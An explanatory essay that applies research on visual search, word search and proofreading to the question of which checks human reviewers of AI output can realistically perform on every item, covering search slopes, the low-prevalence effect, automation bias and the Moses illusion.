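# Surface checks and meaning checks: which reviews of AI output people can keep up with

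## What visual search research measures

People who review AI output usually have many items to check and limited time. A programmer might have forty proposed code changes to approve, or a doctor a morning's worth of drafted replies to patients. Some checks are quick enough to do on every item. Others take so long that the reviewer can do them on only a handful and has to trust the rest. The practical question is which checks a person can do on every item. EU law already relies on such review being effective. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products covered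 by Annex I.

For about a century, psychologists have studied a simpler, related problem called visual search, which means looking for a target in a scene full of other things. *Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2025) gives as examples looking for the cat in the living room, a tumour in a chest X-ray and a typo in a paragraph. Extra items sometimes add almost no time to the search and sometimes add a roughly fixed amount each. What the experiments measured partly determines whether we can conclude that people keep up with AI output whenever a visible mark reveals the faults, and fall behind whenever they have to read.

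### The experiment and its straight line

In the standard experiment a person looks at a display of letters, lines or coloured shapes and has to decide whether a particular target is among them. On half of the trials it is. The person presses one key for "present" and another for "absent", as fast as possible without making mistakes, while the experimenter varies the number of items and records the reaction time. For many tasks the times fall close to a straight line:

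RT = a + bN

N is the number of items on display. The intercept, a, is the time taken by steps that happen once per trial regardless of N, such as pressing the key. The search slope, b, is the extra time each added item takes, in milliseconds per item.

When the target is a red spot among green spots, b, the search time added per item, is close to zero, so searching among a hundred green spots takes barely longer than searching among ten. This is feature search, in which the target differs from everything else in one basic visible property. Finding an S among mirror-reversed S's is much slower. Each extra item adds about 20 to 30 ms when the target is present and about 40 to 60 ms when it is absent.

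The doubling would follow if people inspect items one at a time and stop when they find the target. If each inspection takes t milliseconds, people find a target that is present after an average of (N + 1)/2 inspections, so each added item adds t/2 to the reaction time. When there is no target, they must inspect all N items, so each added item adds the full t.

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) reported the experiments that shaped the field. Six people searched cards carrying 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters, and the background letters were always brown T's and green X's. Sometimes the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the X's and its shape with the other T's, so people could identify it only by the combination of the two. At other times the target was either a blue letter or an S, which people could identify by colour or shape alone.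 When a green T is present, the line fitted to the search times gives 398 + 28.7 × 10 = 685 ms for ten items and 398 + 28.7 × 100 = 3,268 ms for a hundred.

| Target | Correct answer | a (ms) | b (ms per item) | RT for N = 10 | RT for N = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue letter or S | present | 448 | 3.1 | 479 ms | 758 ms |
| Blue letter or S | absent | 514 | 25.1 | 765 ms | 3,024 ms |
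| Green T | present | 398 | 28.7 | 685 ms | 3,268 ms |
| Green T | absent | 397 | 67.1 | 1,068 ms | 7,107 ms |

The cards never held more than 30 letters, so the figures for 100 are extrapolations, and the times when a blue letter or an S was present did not fit a straight line very well. Still, it is clear enough that the gap between the two searches grows with the number of items. When a target is present, the gap is about a fifth of a second with ten items and two and a half seconds with a hundred.

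For review, the "absent" figures probably matter more than the "present" ones, because someone who checks mostly good output spends most of the time confirming that nothing is wrong. Answering "absent" took 25 ms per item even when the target was a blue letter or an S. Treisman and Gelade suggest that people detect such a target automatically if it is there, but tend to scan the display if they don't detect one.

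With one letter on the card, people recognised the green T in 422 ms, the S in 426 ms and the blue letter in 446 ms, so the green T was no harder to judge on its own. The difficulty came from repeating the judgement, and each repetition took longer when the judgement was harder. In a further experiment, each extra item added 20.5 ms to the search for a red O among green O's and red N's, and 55.1 ms to the search for a green T among letters in a very similar blue and green, although the intercepts hardly differed.

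### From two kinds of search to a continuum

Treisman and Gelade explained these results with feature integration theory. They proposed that the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole field at once. To register reliably which colour goes with which shape, people must then attend to one location at a time and join the features there into an object. A blue letter can therefore be detected at the early stage, but finding a green T among brown T's and green X's requires checking locations one by one. The theory also predicts that people whose attention is elsewhere will sometimes join features wrongly and report an object that was never there, an error Treisman called an illusory conjunction.

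Practice did not make the green T easy to find. Two of the six people continued for 1,664 trials, and their search times still rose in a straight line with the number of letters. Treisman and Gelade acknowledged that longer practice or another training method might work, and other researchers had already seen some searches become automatic.

Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, recalls going through a large body of data from one laboratory and finding that search slopes form a continuum, with no gap separating "parallel" search (all items at once) from "serial" search (one after another). Feature searches rarely produce slopes as steep as 15 ms per item, and searches for an S among mirrored S's rarely produce slopes as shallow as 5 ms per item, but the ranges overlap a good deal. Wolfe prefers to call searches more or less efficient.

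Wolfe's own model, guided search, explains the continuum by how well early features guide attention towards likely targets. The better the guidance, the fewer items the searcher has to inspect. Wolfe illustrates this with a thought experiment, for which there are no data. A display of words may contain the name of a capital city, and the searcher has to read the words one by one, which produces some slope K. Printing the letters of every word in reverse order makes the slope steeper. If half the words are red and the searcher knows that any capital will be in black, the searcher skips the red words and the slope falls to K/2. If only one word is black, the slope is zero. Also asking whether the city lies east or west of Zurich raises the intercept but not the slope, because the question concerns only one word.

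In the zero-slope version, colour tells people which word to read, but they don't read any faster. This works only because the experimenter guarantees that the capital is never red. Without that guarantee, people would search just as quickly but miss capitals. Because an easy search can still give a bad result, the effort a check takes and the reliability of its result need separate treatment.

### The dispute over slopes

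Many researchers continued to treat a flat slope as proof of parallel search and a steep one as proof of serial search. *Reconsidering Visual Search* (Kristjánsson, 2015) challenged this interpretation by having eight people search the same kinds of display under different response rules. Under one rule, they pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent". Under another, they pressed a key only if they saw the target and otherwise waited. In one of the tasks, the slope for displays with a target was positive when people had to give both answers but negative when they responded only to targets, meaning that extra items made them faster. The search was identical under both rules, so if slopes showed how attention moves through a display, attention would have to move differently depending on which keys people may press.

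Wolfe's reply accepted the warning about labels and defended the measure. In the conjunction tasks, errors rose more steeply with the number of items when people responded only to targets. People who accept more errors answer faster, so haste could explain some of the flattening. Kristjánsson (2016), in *The Slopes Remain the Same*, then divided reaction times by the proportion of correct answers to combine speed and accuracy in one score. A difference of about 5 ms per item remained in the easier conjunction task, but the difference shrank in the harder one. Kristjánsson conceded that such scores have their own problems and that the two researchers do not disagree on much.

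*A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search* points out that a flat slope is hard to reconcile with one-by-one inspection, but a rising slope does not establish it, because a process that handles all items at once can also slow down as items are added. Treisman and Gelade had already found a slow search that did not look serial. Their subjects sometimes needed around three seconds to find an ellipse of a particular size among larger and smaller ones, yet search times did not increase linearly with the number of items.

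It is still unclear whether people search items one at a time or several at once. In *Parallel or clump-wise serial?*, Duncan and Theeuwes (2026) had forty people look for a fixed shape among mixed shapes. Going from six items to ten added about 93 ms, or roughly 25 ms per item, which is typical of serial search. But in the six-item displays, a second target affected how fast people responded to the first, which suggests that they were taking in several items together. Duncan and Theeuwes propose that attention samples small clumps, perhaps three or four items at a time in the ten-item displays and more in the smaller ones.

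Someone can estimate how long a pile of work will take without settling most of these questions, because the estimate depends on how much time each added item takes, whatever the mechanism. *ATLAS*, which introduces another way of tracking attention during search, describes slopes as mainly general measures of efficiency now, and a reviewer needs little more from them. Kristjánsson's result suggests that reviewers may get through the same material faster when they only have to flag faults than when they have to judge every item, although a few milliseconds in a laboratory are thin evidence for that.

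The difference in scale is a bigger obstacle. Attention can shift without the eyes moving, which lets people get through an item in about 30 ms. The eyes move only three or four times a second, as Wolfe notes, so items that need a direct look take closer to 300 ms each, and reading a page takes many looks. In the review of AI output, the counterpart of b is the per-item load, the time a reviewer needs to review one output to the required depth, which is often several minutes. At five minutes each, a hundred outputs take more than eight hours to review, which is the reason for proposals to limit what reviewers receive.

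Treisman, Kahneman and Burkell, in *Perceptual Objects and the Cost of Filtering* (1983), used the term "filtering cost" for the delay that irrelevant objects cause by being present, even when they are easy to tell apart from the target. For example, someone reading a single word aloud is slightly slower if an unrelated shape is also on the screen, although nobody would confuse the shape with a word. A reviewer looking for three wrong reports among fifty fluent ones has a different task, because the wrong ones look like the others. Calling that task filtering stretches the term from a brief perceptual delay to a judgement about meaning, and makes the task sound as though a glance would be enough.

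### Rare faults and trusted machines

In most search experiments, a target is present half of the time. Faults in the output of a good AI system are much rarer, and people miss rare targets more often, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005, when misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1% (summarised in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). The leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up sooner on a display in which they have found nothing and become less willing to call a doubtful item a target.

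Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where they are rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. People miss even more at still lower rates. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

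Few remedies for the low-prevalence effect work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including forcing people to wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they have not looked at yet. The effect also persists in feature search, so people can overlook even items that are easy to see. Scattering extra trials with known targets through the session, and showing people afterwards where each target had been, improved detection of the real targets, but the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. If that carries over to AI output, planting invented references in a batch would keep reviewers alert to invented references but do little to help them catch wrong dosages.

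Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, compounds the problem. Article 14 mentions it by name and requires providers to enable the people in charge of oversight to "remain aware" of it, but it is doubtful how much awareness helps. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the psychologists Mosier and Skitka to argue that users trust accurate systems more, and that this trust makes them less likely to notice when a system fails. Improving a system therefore makes faults rarer and increases users' trust, and each of these separately makes the remaining faults easier to miss.

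### Surface checks and meaning-level checks

A surface check can be settled by matching, counting or running something, without understanding what the output says. Much of the appeal is that a program can do it, for example by counting words, which avoids the mistakes people make when they are bored or too trusting. A meaning-level check requires understanding the output and comparing it with a source, the facts or what somebody wanted.

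A teacher with thirty book reports wants to know which pupils have not read the book. The teacher could count the words in each report, which is a surface check, or read each report with the novel in mind, which is a meaning-level check. If ten pupils have not read the book, flagging reports under 300 words might catch eight of them and wrongly accuse two of the twenty who have read it. Those figures express the diagnostic value of length, which is how well this surface property predicts whether a pupil has read the book.

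Surface checks resemble feature search in taking little effort, but they take almost no time per item because a machine does them. A program can count the 290 words in a report almost instantly, although a person couldn't see the total at a glance. The speed of a check doesn't indicate its diagnostic value, since the count would take the same time whether it caught all ten pupils or none.

The example also supplies the four questions to ask about any review task:

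- **What is the reviewer looking for?** The teacher wants the pupils who skipped the book. A short report is only a sign of one.
- **What does each item cost?** The word count takes perhaps a second. A careful reading might take ten minutes, which makes five hours for the class.
- **What does the surface check miss?** Two pupils wrote at length about a book they had never opened.
- **What happens when the producer adapts to it?** Once the pupils hear about the threshold, the ones who skipped the book will write 301 words. The count will be as cheap as before and will catch none of them.

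## Finding a named word and finding a word by its meaning

AI output is mostly text, so searching a list of words is a closer laboratory parallel to reviewing it than searching for letters or coloured shapes. Experiments compare two kinds of word search. In one, people know the exact word they want, such as "raven". In the other, called categorical search, they know only what the word means and have to find, for example, any bird. Reviewers do both. A reviewer checking that a letter never mentions a former client by name is looking for one string of characters, while a reviewer checking that it never criticises the client is looking for something that could be worded in many ways.

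In an early version of the comparison, Neisser and Beller (1965), in *Searching through word lists*, found that people scanned lists for "any animal" much more slowly than for a known word or a member of a small fixed set. They proposed that people process a printed word in two stages, first examining the word itself and then the information about it stored in memory. Presumably someone looking for a known word can usually stop after the first stage, while someone looking for animals needs the second stage for every word.

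### Ravens and birds

A later experiment recorded where people looked as they searched. Vibert, Braasch and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Developing Sensitivity to Orthographic and Semantic Cues During Visual Search*, had 114 French pupils aged 10 to 16 search columns of nine nouns. Before each column, the pupil saw either the target word, such as *corbeau* (raven), or the name of a category, such as *oiseau* (bird), of which the column contained one example. The pupil then clicked on the target as fast as possible. Vibert and colleagues also timed how quickly each pupil could click on a blank rectangle, and subtracted that time so that clumsiness with a mouse would not count as slow searching. These are the average times for lists in which the other eight words had nothing to do with the target:

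| Grade (average age) | Named word | Category | Category ÷ named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth (10.7) | 1.96 s | 4.44 s | 2.3 |
| Seventh (12.9) | 1.40 s | 3.50 s | 2.5 |
| Ninth (15.0) | 1.24 s | 3.35 s | 2.7 |

Older pupils were faster at both tasks, but the category search remained more than twice as slow at every age.

Searching by category was also less accurate than searching for a known word. Pupils clicked on the wrong word in 113 of 1,368 trials (8.3%) when they knew only the category, and in 4 of 1,368 (0.3%) when they knew the word. In the category task, the error rate was 12.1% on lists that contained four words associated with the target, such as "perch" and "plumage" for the raven, compared with 5.3% on neutral lists. Most of the wrong clicks on the lists with associated words landed on one of those words.

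The eye movements explain much of the difference in speed. Pupils who knew the word looked directly at only about half of the other eight words, and stopped as soon as they reached the target. They could probably dismiss many words from the corner of the eye, because a word that is too short or has the wrong first letter can't be *corbeau*. Pupils who knew only the category looked at six or seven of the eight and spent longer on each. They sometimes kept searching after looking at the target. For the ninth graders, looking at six or seven words instead of four would multiply the search time by about 1.6, so the longer looks and the extra checking probably account for the rest of the 2.7-fold difference.

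Among fifth and ninth graders, better readers found category targets considerably faster, but the link between reading skill and speed was much weaker for named targets. This fits the idea that people have to read to find a category target but can mostly match letters to find a named one. However, the reading test required pupils to underline animal names in rows of nouns, which is itself a category search, so the choice of test may explain some of the stronger link.

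Every list had nine words, so the experiment can't show how search time grows with list length. Every list also contained a target, so participants never had to confirm that one was absent, which reviewers usually have to do.

Adults also search more slowly by category, but the gap can be much smaller. Stanovich, West and Pollak (1978), in *The Effect of Orthographic Structure on Word Recognition in a Visual Search*, gave 24 undergraduates sheets of 80 five-letter words and had them cross out the 20 targets on each sheet. Crossing out every "table" took 23.0 seconds, and crossing out every item of clothing took 29.1 seconds, about a quarter longer. Crossing out three named words ("party", "house" and "world") took 28.9 seconds, about as long as clothing. Much of the extra time for clothing may therefore have come from not having a single known letter pattern to look for, and less from having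 to think about meaning. However, the test probably understates how much slower category search is, because the items of clothing were always the same five words, each appearing four times on a sheet, and the students could have learned them.

Changing the other 60 items on the sheet from real words to jumbles such as "rtfno" made almost no difference to how long the students took to find "table" (23.0 seconds among real words, 22.9 among jumbles). This suggests that they were hardly reading the other items. Finding a word for clothing took 24.0 seconds among jumbles, five seconds less than among real words. Jumbles have no meaning to look up, so the students could dismiss them sooner.

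These students were no less accurate when they searched by category. On average they missed 0.83 of the 20 "tables" and 0.29 of the 20 items of clothing. But in *Orthographic versus Semantic Matching in Visual Search for Words within Lists*, Léger, Rouet and colleagues (2012) found that words associated with the target led adults to choose wrong answers in a category search without significantly slowing them down. So a reviewer who finishes a batch at the usual pace may still have picked out the wrong things.

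### When a category speeds up the search

Knowing about categories can also save time. Karlin and Bower (1976), in *Semantic category effects in visual word search*, tested whether people find a tree name faster among colour names than among other tree names. Students saw slides of two, four or six words and reported whether a target was present. One group of 16 looked for a single word, which the experimenter read out before each slide. A second group looked for any of three words and a third for any of six. The students knew all the possible targets in advance, unlike Vibert's pupils, who searched for any bird.

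The search slopes, in milliseconds per word, were as follows:

| Possible targets | Absent, same category | Absent, other category | Present, same category | Present, other category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 127 | about the same | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 248 | 191 | 117 | 102 |
| 6 | 272 | 159 | 108 | 73 |

With one target, it made no difference whether the other words were trees or colours. Many students felt they had not really been reading. Someone looking for "maple" can check for an initial "m" and move on.

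That shortcut fails with six targets because the six words have no single letter or shape in common. A student looking for the names of six trees among other tree names has to compare each word with all six. When the other words are colours, the student only has to decide whether each word names a tree, because every tree is a target. The time per word when no target is present falls from 272 ms among other trees to 159 ms among colours.

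Karlin and Bower quantify this with a simple model. Reading a word and categorising it takes an estimated 156 ms. Reading it and comparing it with the targets in memory takes 124 ms for one target, 232 ms for three and 254 ms for six. In the model, students compare when there is one target, because that is faster, and categorise when there are six, because categorising is then much faster. For three targets the model assumes an even mixture of the two, which gives 0.5 × 156 + 0.5 × 232 = 194 ms per word, close to the measured 191. Karlin and Bower chose the mixture to fit the data, so the close match doesn't confirm the model, and they didn't claim that its details were right.

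A reviewer gets this saving only if the faults belong to a different category from everything else in the text. If a weather report should contain no medical advice, any medical word in it is suspect. But a wrong temperature belongs to the same category as the correct ones, so knowing the category doesn't help the reviewer find it.

Henderson and Chard (1978), in *Semantic effects in visual word detection with visual similarity controlled*, doubted that category made no difference when people looked for a single word. They thought Karlin and Bower's students had relied on cues such as word length, which ranged from three to six letters. They also blamed the distinctive outlines of lowercase print, although Karlin and Bower reported typing the words in capitals. Henderson and Chard therefore used only four-letter words in capitals and balanced how many letters the target shared with the other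 words.

Under those conditions, category did matter. When the target was absent, each added word took 150 ms if the words belonged to the target's category and 125 ms if they belonged to another. When the target was present, the times were 76 and 66 ms, a difference too small to be reliable with 15 people. Two further experiments, with columns of 12 words, showed the same pattern. People looking for LION took longer to confirm that it was absent from a list of animals than from a list of boys' names.

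The disagreement is therefore about what happens without easy visual cues. Ordinary text has many of these cues because words differ in length and shape, so Karlin and Bower's single-target result is probably the better guide to finding one name in a document. But Henderson and Chard's result suggests that people take in some of a word's meaning even when its spelling would be enough to reject it.

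### How sharp the division is

Searching for a named word is not feature search, because the word does not stand out from plain text. Knowing the word lets people reject other words quickly, but they still have to work through them. Vibert and colleagues note that a word "pops out" only if it is printed in a distinctive font or colour. In Karlin and Bower's experiment, each added word increased search time by 68 ms even when the single target was present, whereas each added item increased it by about 3 ms in Treisman and Gelade's search for a blue letter or an S.

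Even a visible mark is not always enough if people also need to read the marked word. Lawrence (1971), in *Two studies of visual search for word targets with controlled rates*, flashed words at people in rapid succession, with the target in capitals. People identified the target easily if it came last, but if other words followed it, they identified it less often as the rate increased.

Meaning and appearance affect both kinds of word search. In Vibert's experiment, pupils looking for the word "raven" were slower when the list contained associated words such as "forest". Pupils looking for any bird spent longer on words that resembled *corbeau* (raven), such as *chameau* (camel), although nobody had told them that the bird was a raven. Vibert and colleagues favour the explanation that the category name brings likely examples to mind, which makes words that look like those examples harder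 to dismiss. How much each matters depends on the task. According to *Task-dependent sensitisation of perceptual and semantic processing during visual search for words*, lookalikes attract more attention and take longer to reject when people know the exact word, and associated words take longer to reject when people have only a clue to its meaning.

#### Practice

Practice can make some searches nearly automatic. Schneider and Shiffrin (1977) distinguished consistent mapping, in which targets never appear as background items, from varied mapping, in which the same item can be a target on one trial and background on the next. As Henderson and Chard summarise the theory, people who practise extensively with consistent mapping come to detect even an arbitrary set of targets automatically, however many items there are. Fisk (1982), in *Generalization of Memory Scanning and Visual Search Principles*,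 extended the research to words and categories of words, and found that with varied mapping, search times rose linearly with the number of comparisons.

The theory has critics. In *Is Consistent Mapping Necessary for High-Speed Search?*, Durso, Cooke and colleagues had people report the largest digit in a display, so a 7 might be the answer on one trial but not the next. Practice still reduced the effect of adding digits. *Visual-memory search* suggests instead that practised people simply check fewer features of each item, and questions whether automatic search is a different kind of process.

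Training works best when the targets stay the same, which is rare in fact-checking. A moderator may look for the same ten banned words every day, but someone checking prescriptions has no such fixed list, because "5 mg" is correct in one note and wrong in the next. Practice may help that person find doses faster, but it can't make "5 mg" a reliable sign of error.

#### Pictures

Psychologists have also tested whether meaning can draw people towards a pictured object before they recognise it. If it can, a reviewer might be able to spot a kind of content without inspecting everything. Some experiments found that people looking for one object tended to look early at related objects that didn't resemble it. But Daffron and Davis (2016) point out in *Target templates specify visual, not semantic, features to guide search* that participants in these experiments had studied the pictures beforehand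 and saw them repeatedly, so they may have been drawn to particular pictures they remembered.

Daffron and Davis used a different test, based on the fact that people search more slowly when a target could be either of two kinds of object than when they know which kind to expect. If meaning guides search, this slowdown should be smaller for locks and keys, which belong together, than for clocks and keys, which don't. Daffron and Davis concluded that appearance guides people towards targets and that meaning affects only how people recognise each item. Ignoring objects seems to work differently, since in their earlier experiments, having to ignore two kinds of object caused no extra slowdown if the two were related in meaning.

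Strategy may explain some of the conflict. Madrid and Hout (2019), in *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior*, describe an experiment in which people learned to call meaningless shapes by names such as "elephant" and "pencil". The categories of those names affected the search slope when people waited passively to notice the target, but not when they actively searched for it.

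Newer evidence strongly supports a role for meaning in rejecting items. In *Unpacking similarity effects in visual memory search*, Shang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had 64 people memorise pictures of either animate or inanimate things and then decide whether each new picture was one they had memorised. Shared category, related meaning and visual similarity each separately affected how long people took to reject a picture they had not memorised. But the pictures appeared one at a time, so the experiment could not test where people look first. Vibert's findings also fit a role for meaning in rejection, since pupils searching by category looked longer at words associated with the target but did not look at them more often. On balance, people mostly seem to have to look at an item before its meaning can help them.

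#### Holding many targets in mind

Real reviewers usually have a list of things to look for. Psychologists call this hybrid search, because people search a display and their own memory at the same time. Boettcher and Wolfe (2015), in *Searching for the right word*, had ten people memorise 2, 4, 8 or 16 words and then find whichever one of them appeared in a display of 2 to 16 words. Search times rose in a straight line with the number of words on display, but only with the logarithm of the number memorised. The pattern is roughly

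RT = a + N(b + c log₂M)

where N is the number of words on display, M is the number in memory, and a, b and c are constants. Going from two memorised words to four adds about as much time per displayed word as going from eight to sixteen.

A possible reason is that people gather evidence for all the memorised words at once. The more words they hold in memory, the more likely it is that one will seem to match by accident, so they wait for stronger evidence before answering, and the necessary delay grows with the logarithm of the number of words. The pattern also held when 12 people searched for words from songs, speeches and other texts they knew by heart, the longest of which supplied 86 target words. Madrid and Hout report that it also extends to categories of objects, although people find those harder to search for than specific pictures.

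Doubling a reviewer's checklist therefore adds less time than doubling the document. The search is still slow. With 16 words in memory and 16 on display, people took about 3.5 seconds to find the target, compared with 2.7 seconds in a similar experiment with pictures. Boettcher and Wolfe suggest that people probably have to look directly at each word to read it, which they don't need to do with pictures.

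### Searching 10,000 words

These slopes give a rough estimate of how long a reviewer would take to search a long document. If a 10,000-word report contains none of the target words, the slopes for absent targets apply. Searching it for one name at 127 ms per word would take 10,000 × 0.127 = 1,270 seconds, or about 21 minutes. Searching it for six words among others of the same category, at 272 ms per word, would take 2,720 seconds, or about 45 minutes.

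| Search | ms per word | Words per minute | Time for 10,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One named word | 127 | 472 | 21 minutes |
| Six named words, other category | 159 | 377 | 27 minutes |
| Six named words, same category | 272 | 221 | 45 minutes |

Karlin and Bower never showed more than six words at once, so these totals extrapolate far beyond their results and leave out fatigue and boredom. In the middle row, students seem to have categorised each word. Stanovich's students worked more slowly. At their pace, crossing out the clothing words among 10,000 words would take about an hour, part of it spent drawing lines through 2,500 words.

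A common rule of thumb is that adults silently read ordinary prose at 200 to 300 words a minute, so 10,000 words take 33 to 50 minutes. The estimates for categorising range from 27 minutes to an hour. Sorting words by meaning therefore takes roughly as long as reading them, as expected if people have to read a word to categorise it. Looking for a single name is perhaps twice as fast, but the time saved hardly matters in practice because a computer can find a name in 10,000 words almost instantly.

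Checking AI output probably takes longer than even the slowest of these times. People in these experiments could tell that a raven is a bird by reading one word, and they never had to judge whether a statement was true. In the sentence "The trial enrolled 240 patients", a reader can recognise 240 as a number in a fraction of a second, but checking that figure means opening the trial's report and finding the number there. None of the search slopes includes the time for that.

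## Proofreading for misspellings, wrong words and false statements

People who review AI output rarely know in advance which word they are looking for. They read connected text and watch for anything wrong, and some mistakes take much more understanding to notice than others. This invented museum notice contains four:

> The museum's new whale gallery opens on 3 March with 40 exhibits. Vistiors walk under the skeleton of a blue whale, the largest fish that has ever lived. Twelve of the exhibits are models and the other 38 are real specimens. Tickets are available form the front desk.

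| Error | What reveals it | What the reader must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Vistiors" | The word itself | Notice that these letters don't spell a word |
| "form" | The rest of the sentence | Identify the word and see that it doesn't fit |
| 40 exhibits | Another sentence in the notice | Remember the 40, add 12 and 38, and compare |
| "fish" | Facts outside the notice | Know that whales are mammals, and think of it at the right moment |

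The table roughly orders the errors by how far the reader must look beyond the word itself to catch them. A spellchecker can catch "Vistiors" by looking it up in a dictionary, which is a surface check. The other errors require checking the meaning. An error further along isn't harder for everyone to catch, since many people would spot the fish before they did the sum. But if the gallery really opens on 5 March, careful reading won't reveal the mistake, and the reader has to ask the museum.

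### Non-words and wrong words

Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, compared proofreading for misspellings with proofreading for wrong words. They tracked the eye movements of 96 young adults, who first read sentences for understanding and then proofread 90 others, 30 of which contained an error. Half looked for non-words, such as "trcak" for "track". The other half looked for real words in the wrong place, such as "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about runners training.

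| | Looking for non-words | Looking for wrong words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught | 89% | 81% |
| Correct sentences flagged by mistake | 2% | 3–4% |
| Ordinary reading, words per minute | 327 | 304 |
| Proofreading, words per minute | 299 | 226 |
| First look at the error | 375 ms | 330 ms |
| Total time on the error | 513 ms | 710 ms |
| Chance of going back to the error | 28% | 46% |

At these speeds, proofreading a 10,000-word report would take 33 minutes for non-words and 44 minutes for wrong words. The people who looked for wrong words also missed more errors.

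The eye movements suggest why. People paused longer when they first reached a non-word, presumably because they could already see something was wrong. They often moved past a wrong word and came back to it, probably after finding that the sentence made no sense.

Checking for wrong words also slowed people down on correct ones. Some sentences contained a correct but unexpected word, such as "roses" where most readers would expect a gardener to pull up "weeds". In ordinary reading, people spent about 20 ms longer on the unexpected word than on the expected one. The difference was about the same (17 ms) when they were looking for non-words, but it rose to 75 ms when they were looking for wrong words, because they had to decide whether each surprising word was a mistake.

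In *One page of text*, people took longer to check a page for spelling than to read it normally, and they understood less of it. A reviewer who is looking for typos may therefore be less likely to notice a false statement, such as "a whale is a fish." This is a good reason to leave typos to a spellchecker.

### Errors of meaning in longer passages

The gap between surface errors and errors of meaning is wider in longer texts. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 24 young and 24 older adults passages of about 350 words, each containing eight errors of spelling, eight of grammar and eight of meaning. Some meaning errors replaced a word with a related one, such as "sun" with "moon", and others swapped two words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers". Participants had seven minutes per passage, several times as long as one reading takes. They found and corrected 76% of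 the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors.

Finding the errors was the main difficulty. Each person also corrected two passages with every error marked in bold italics, and overall accuracy was 83% on these, compared with 59% on the unmarked passages. Marking raised accuracy by 37 percentage points for meaning errors, 19 for grammar errors and 16 for spelling errors. People missed 39% of the unmarked errors but gave a wrong correction for only 7% of the marked ones.

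Older adults were as good as young adults at finding spelling errors but worse at finding errors in grammar and meaning. Shafto attributes this difference to the attention needed to combine information from several words. Shafto also cites earlier work in which background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context but not at finding misspellings.

Shafto's "meaning" category includes both contradictions and false statements, but noticing them seems to take different abilities. In another study Shafto cites, older adults were as good as young adults at noticing violations of general knowledge but worse at noticing contradictions within a text, especially when the conflicting sentences were not next to each other. Someone reviewing a long AI-written report needs both the general knowledge to notice false statements and the memory of earlier text to notice contradictions.

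These detection rates are probably higher than reviewers of AI output would achieve. Shafto's passages had an error about every 15 words, and a third of the sentences that Schotter's participants proofread contained one. Good AI output contains far fewer errors, and the prevalence effect suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

### The Moses illusion

People also miss false statements that contradict something they know. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people in the original experiment gave the expected answer to 52% of such questions, despite knowing the relevant fact and being warned that some questions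 might be faulty.

The leading explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember only until enough of it fits. The animals and the Ark fit the story of Noah, and Moses is another figure from the Old Testament, so people accept the sentence. The illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson used "Nixon", who has nothing to do with the story. Readers could miss the "fish" in the museum notice in the same way, because everything else in the sentence is true of blue whales.

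Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. They told some people to answer literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people always noticed the wrong name, ignoring it should have been harder, because it adds a step, but those told to ignore mistakes were faster and made fewer errors.

In one experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach made the right response to a faulty question even easier to give by including the option "This question can't be answered in this form" with every question. The 200 participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and still answered 53% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. The researchers then asked directly for the fact each faulty question had got wrong, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Even when people knew the fact,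 they had answered 52% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

In a later experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, which helped a little. They fell for an average of 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.6 among students with no money at stake. Telling reviewers to concentrate therefore seems unlikely to achieve much.

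Other changes had larger effects. Erickson and Mattson cut the rate to 26.5% by turning the questions into statements that began with the doubtful name ("Moses took two animals...") and asking whether they were true. They changed the word order and the task together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Later researchers found that the illusion is weaker among people with expertise in the subject and when the text is harder to process. A fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion, also reduced it.

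The true-or-false version is closer to reviewing, because reviewers judge statements rather than answer questions. People still accepted about a quarter of the false statements that they knew enough to reject. A reviewer could probably do better by turning each claim into a direct question, such as "Who built the Ark?", and answering it before looking back at the text. But a page may contain dozens of names, dates and numbers, and each would need its own question.

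### Why fluent AI text is hard to check

Language models make few spelling mistakes. In a person's draft, a string of typos suggests haste, so the reader has a reason to check the facts more carefully. Typos are easy to spot, but a draft without them can still contain false statements. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) collects false statements from published corrections to well-proofread articles, where readers had little warning from the spelling and grammar. Nearly all AI output looks well proofread, so readers can infer almost nothing from clean spelling about how much care went into the content.

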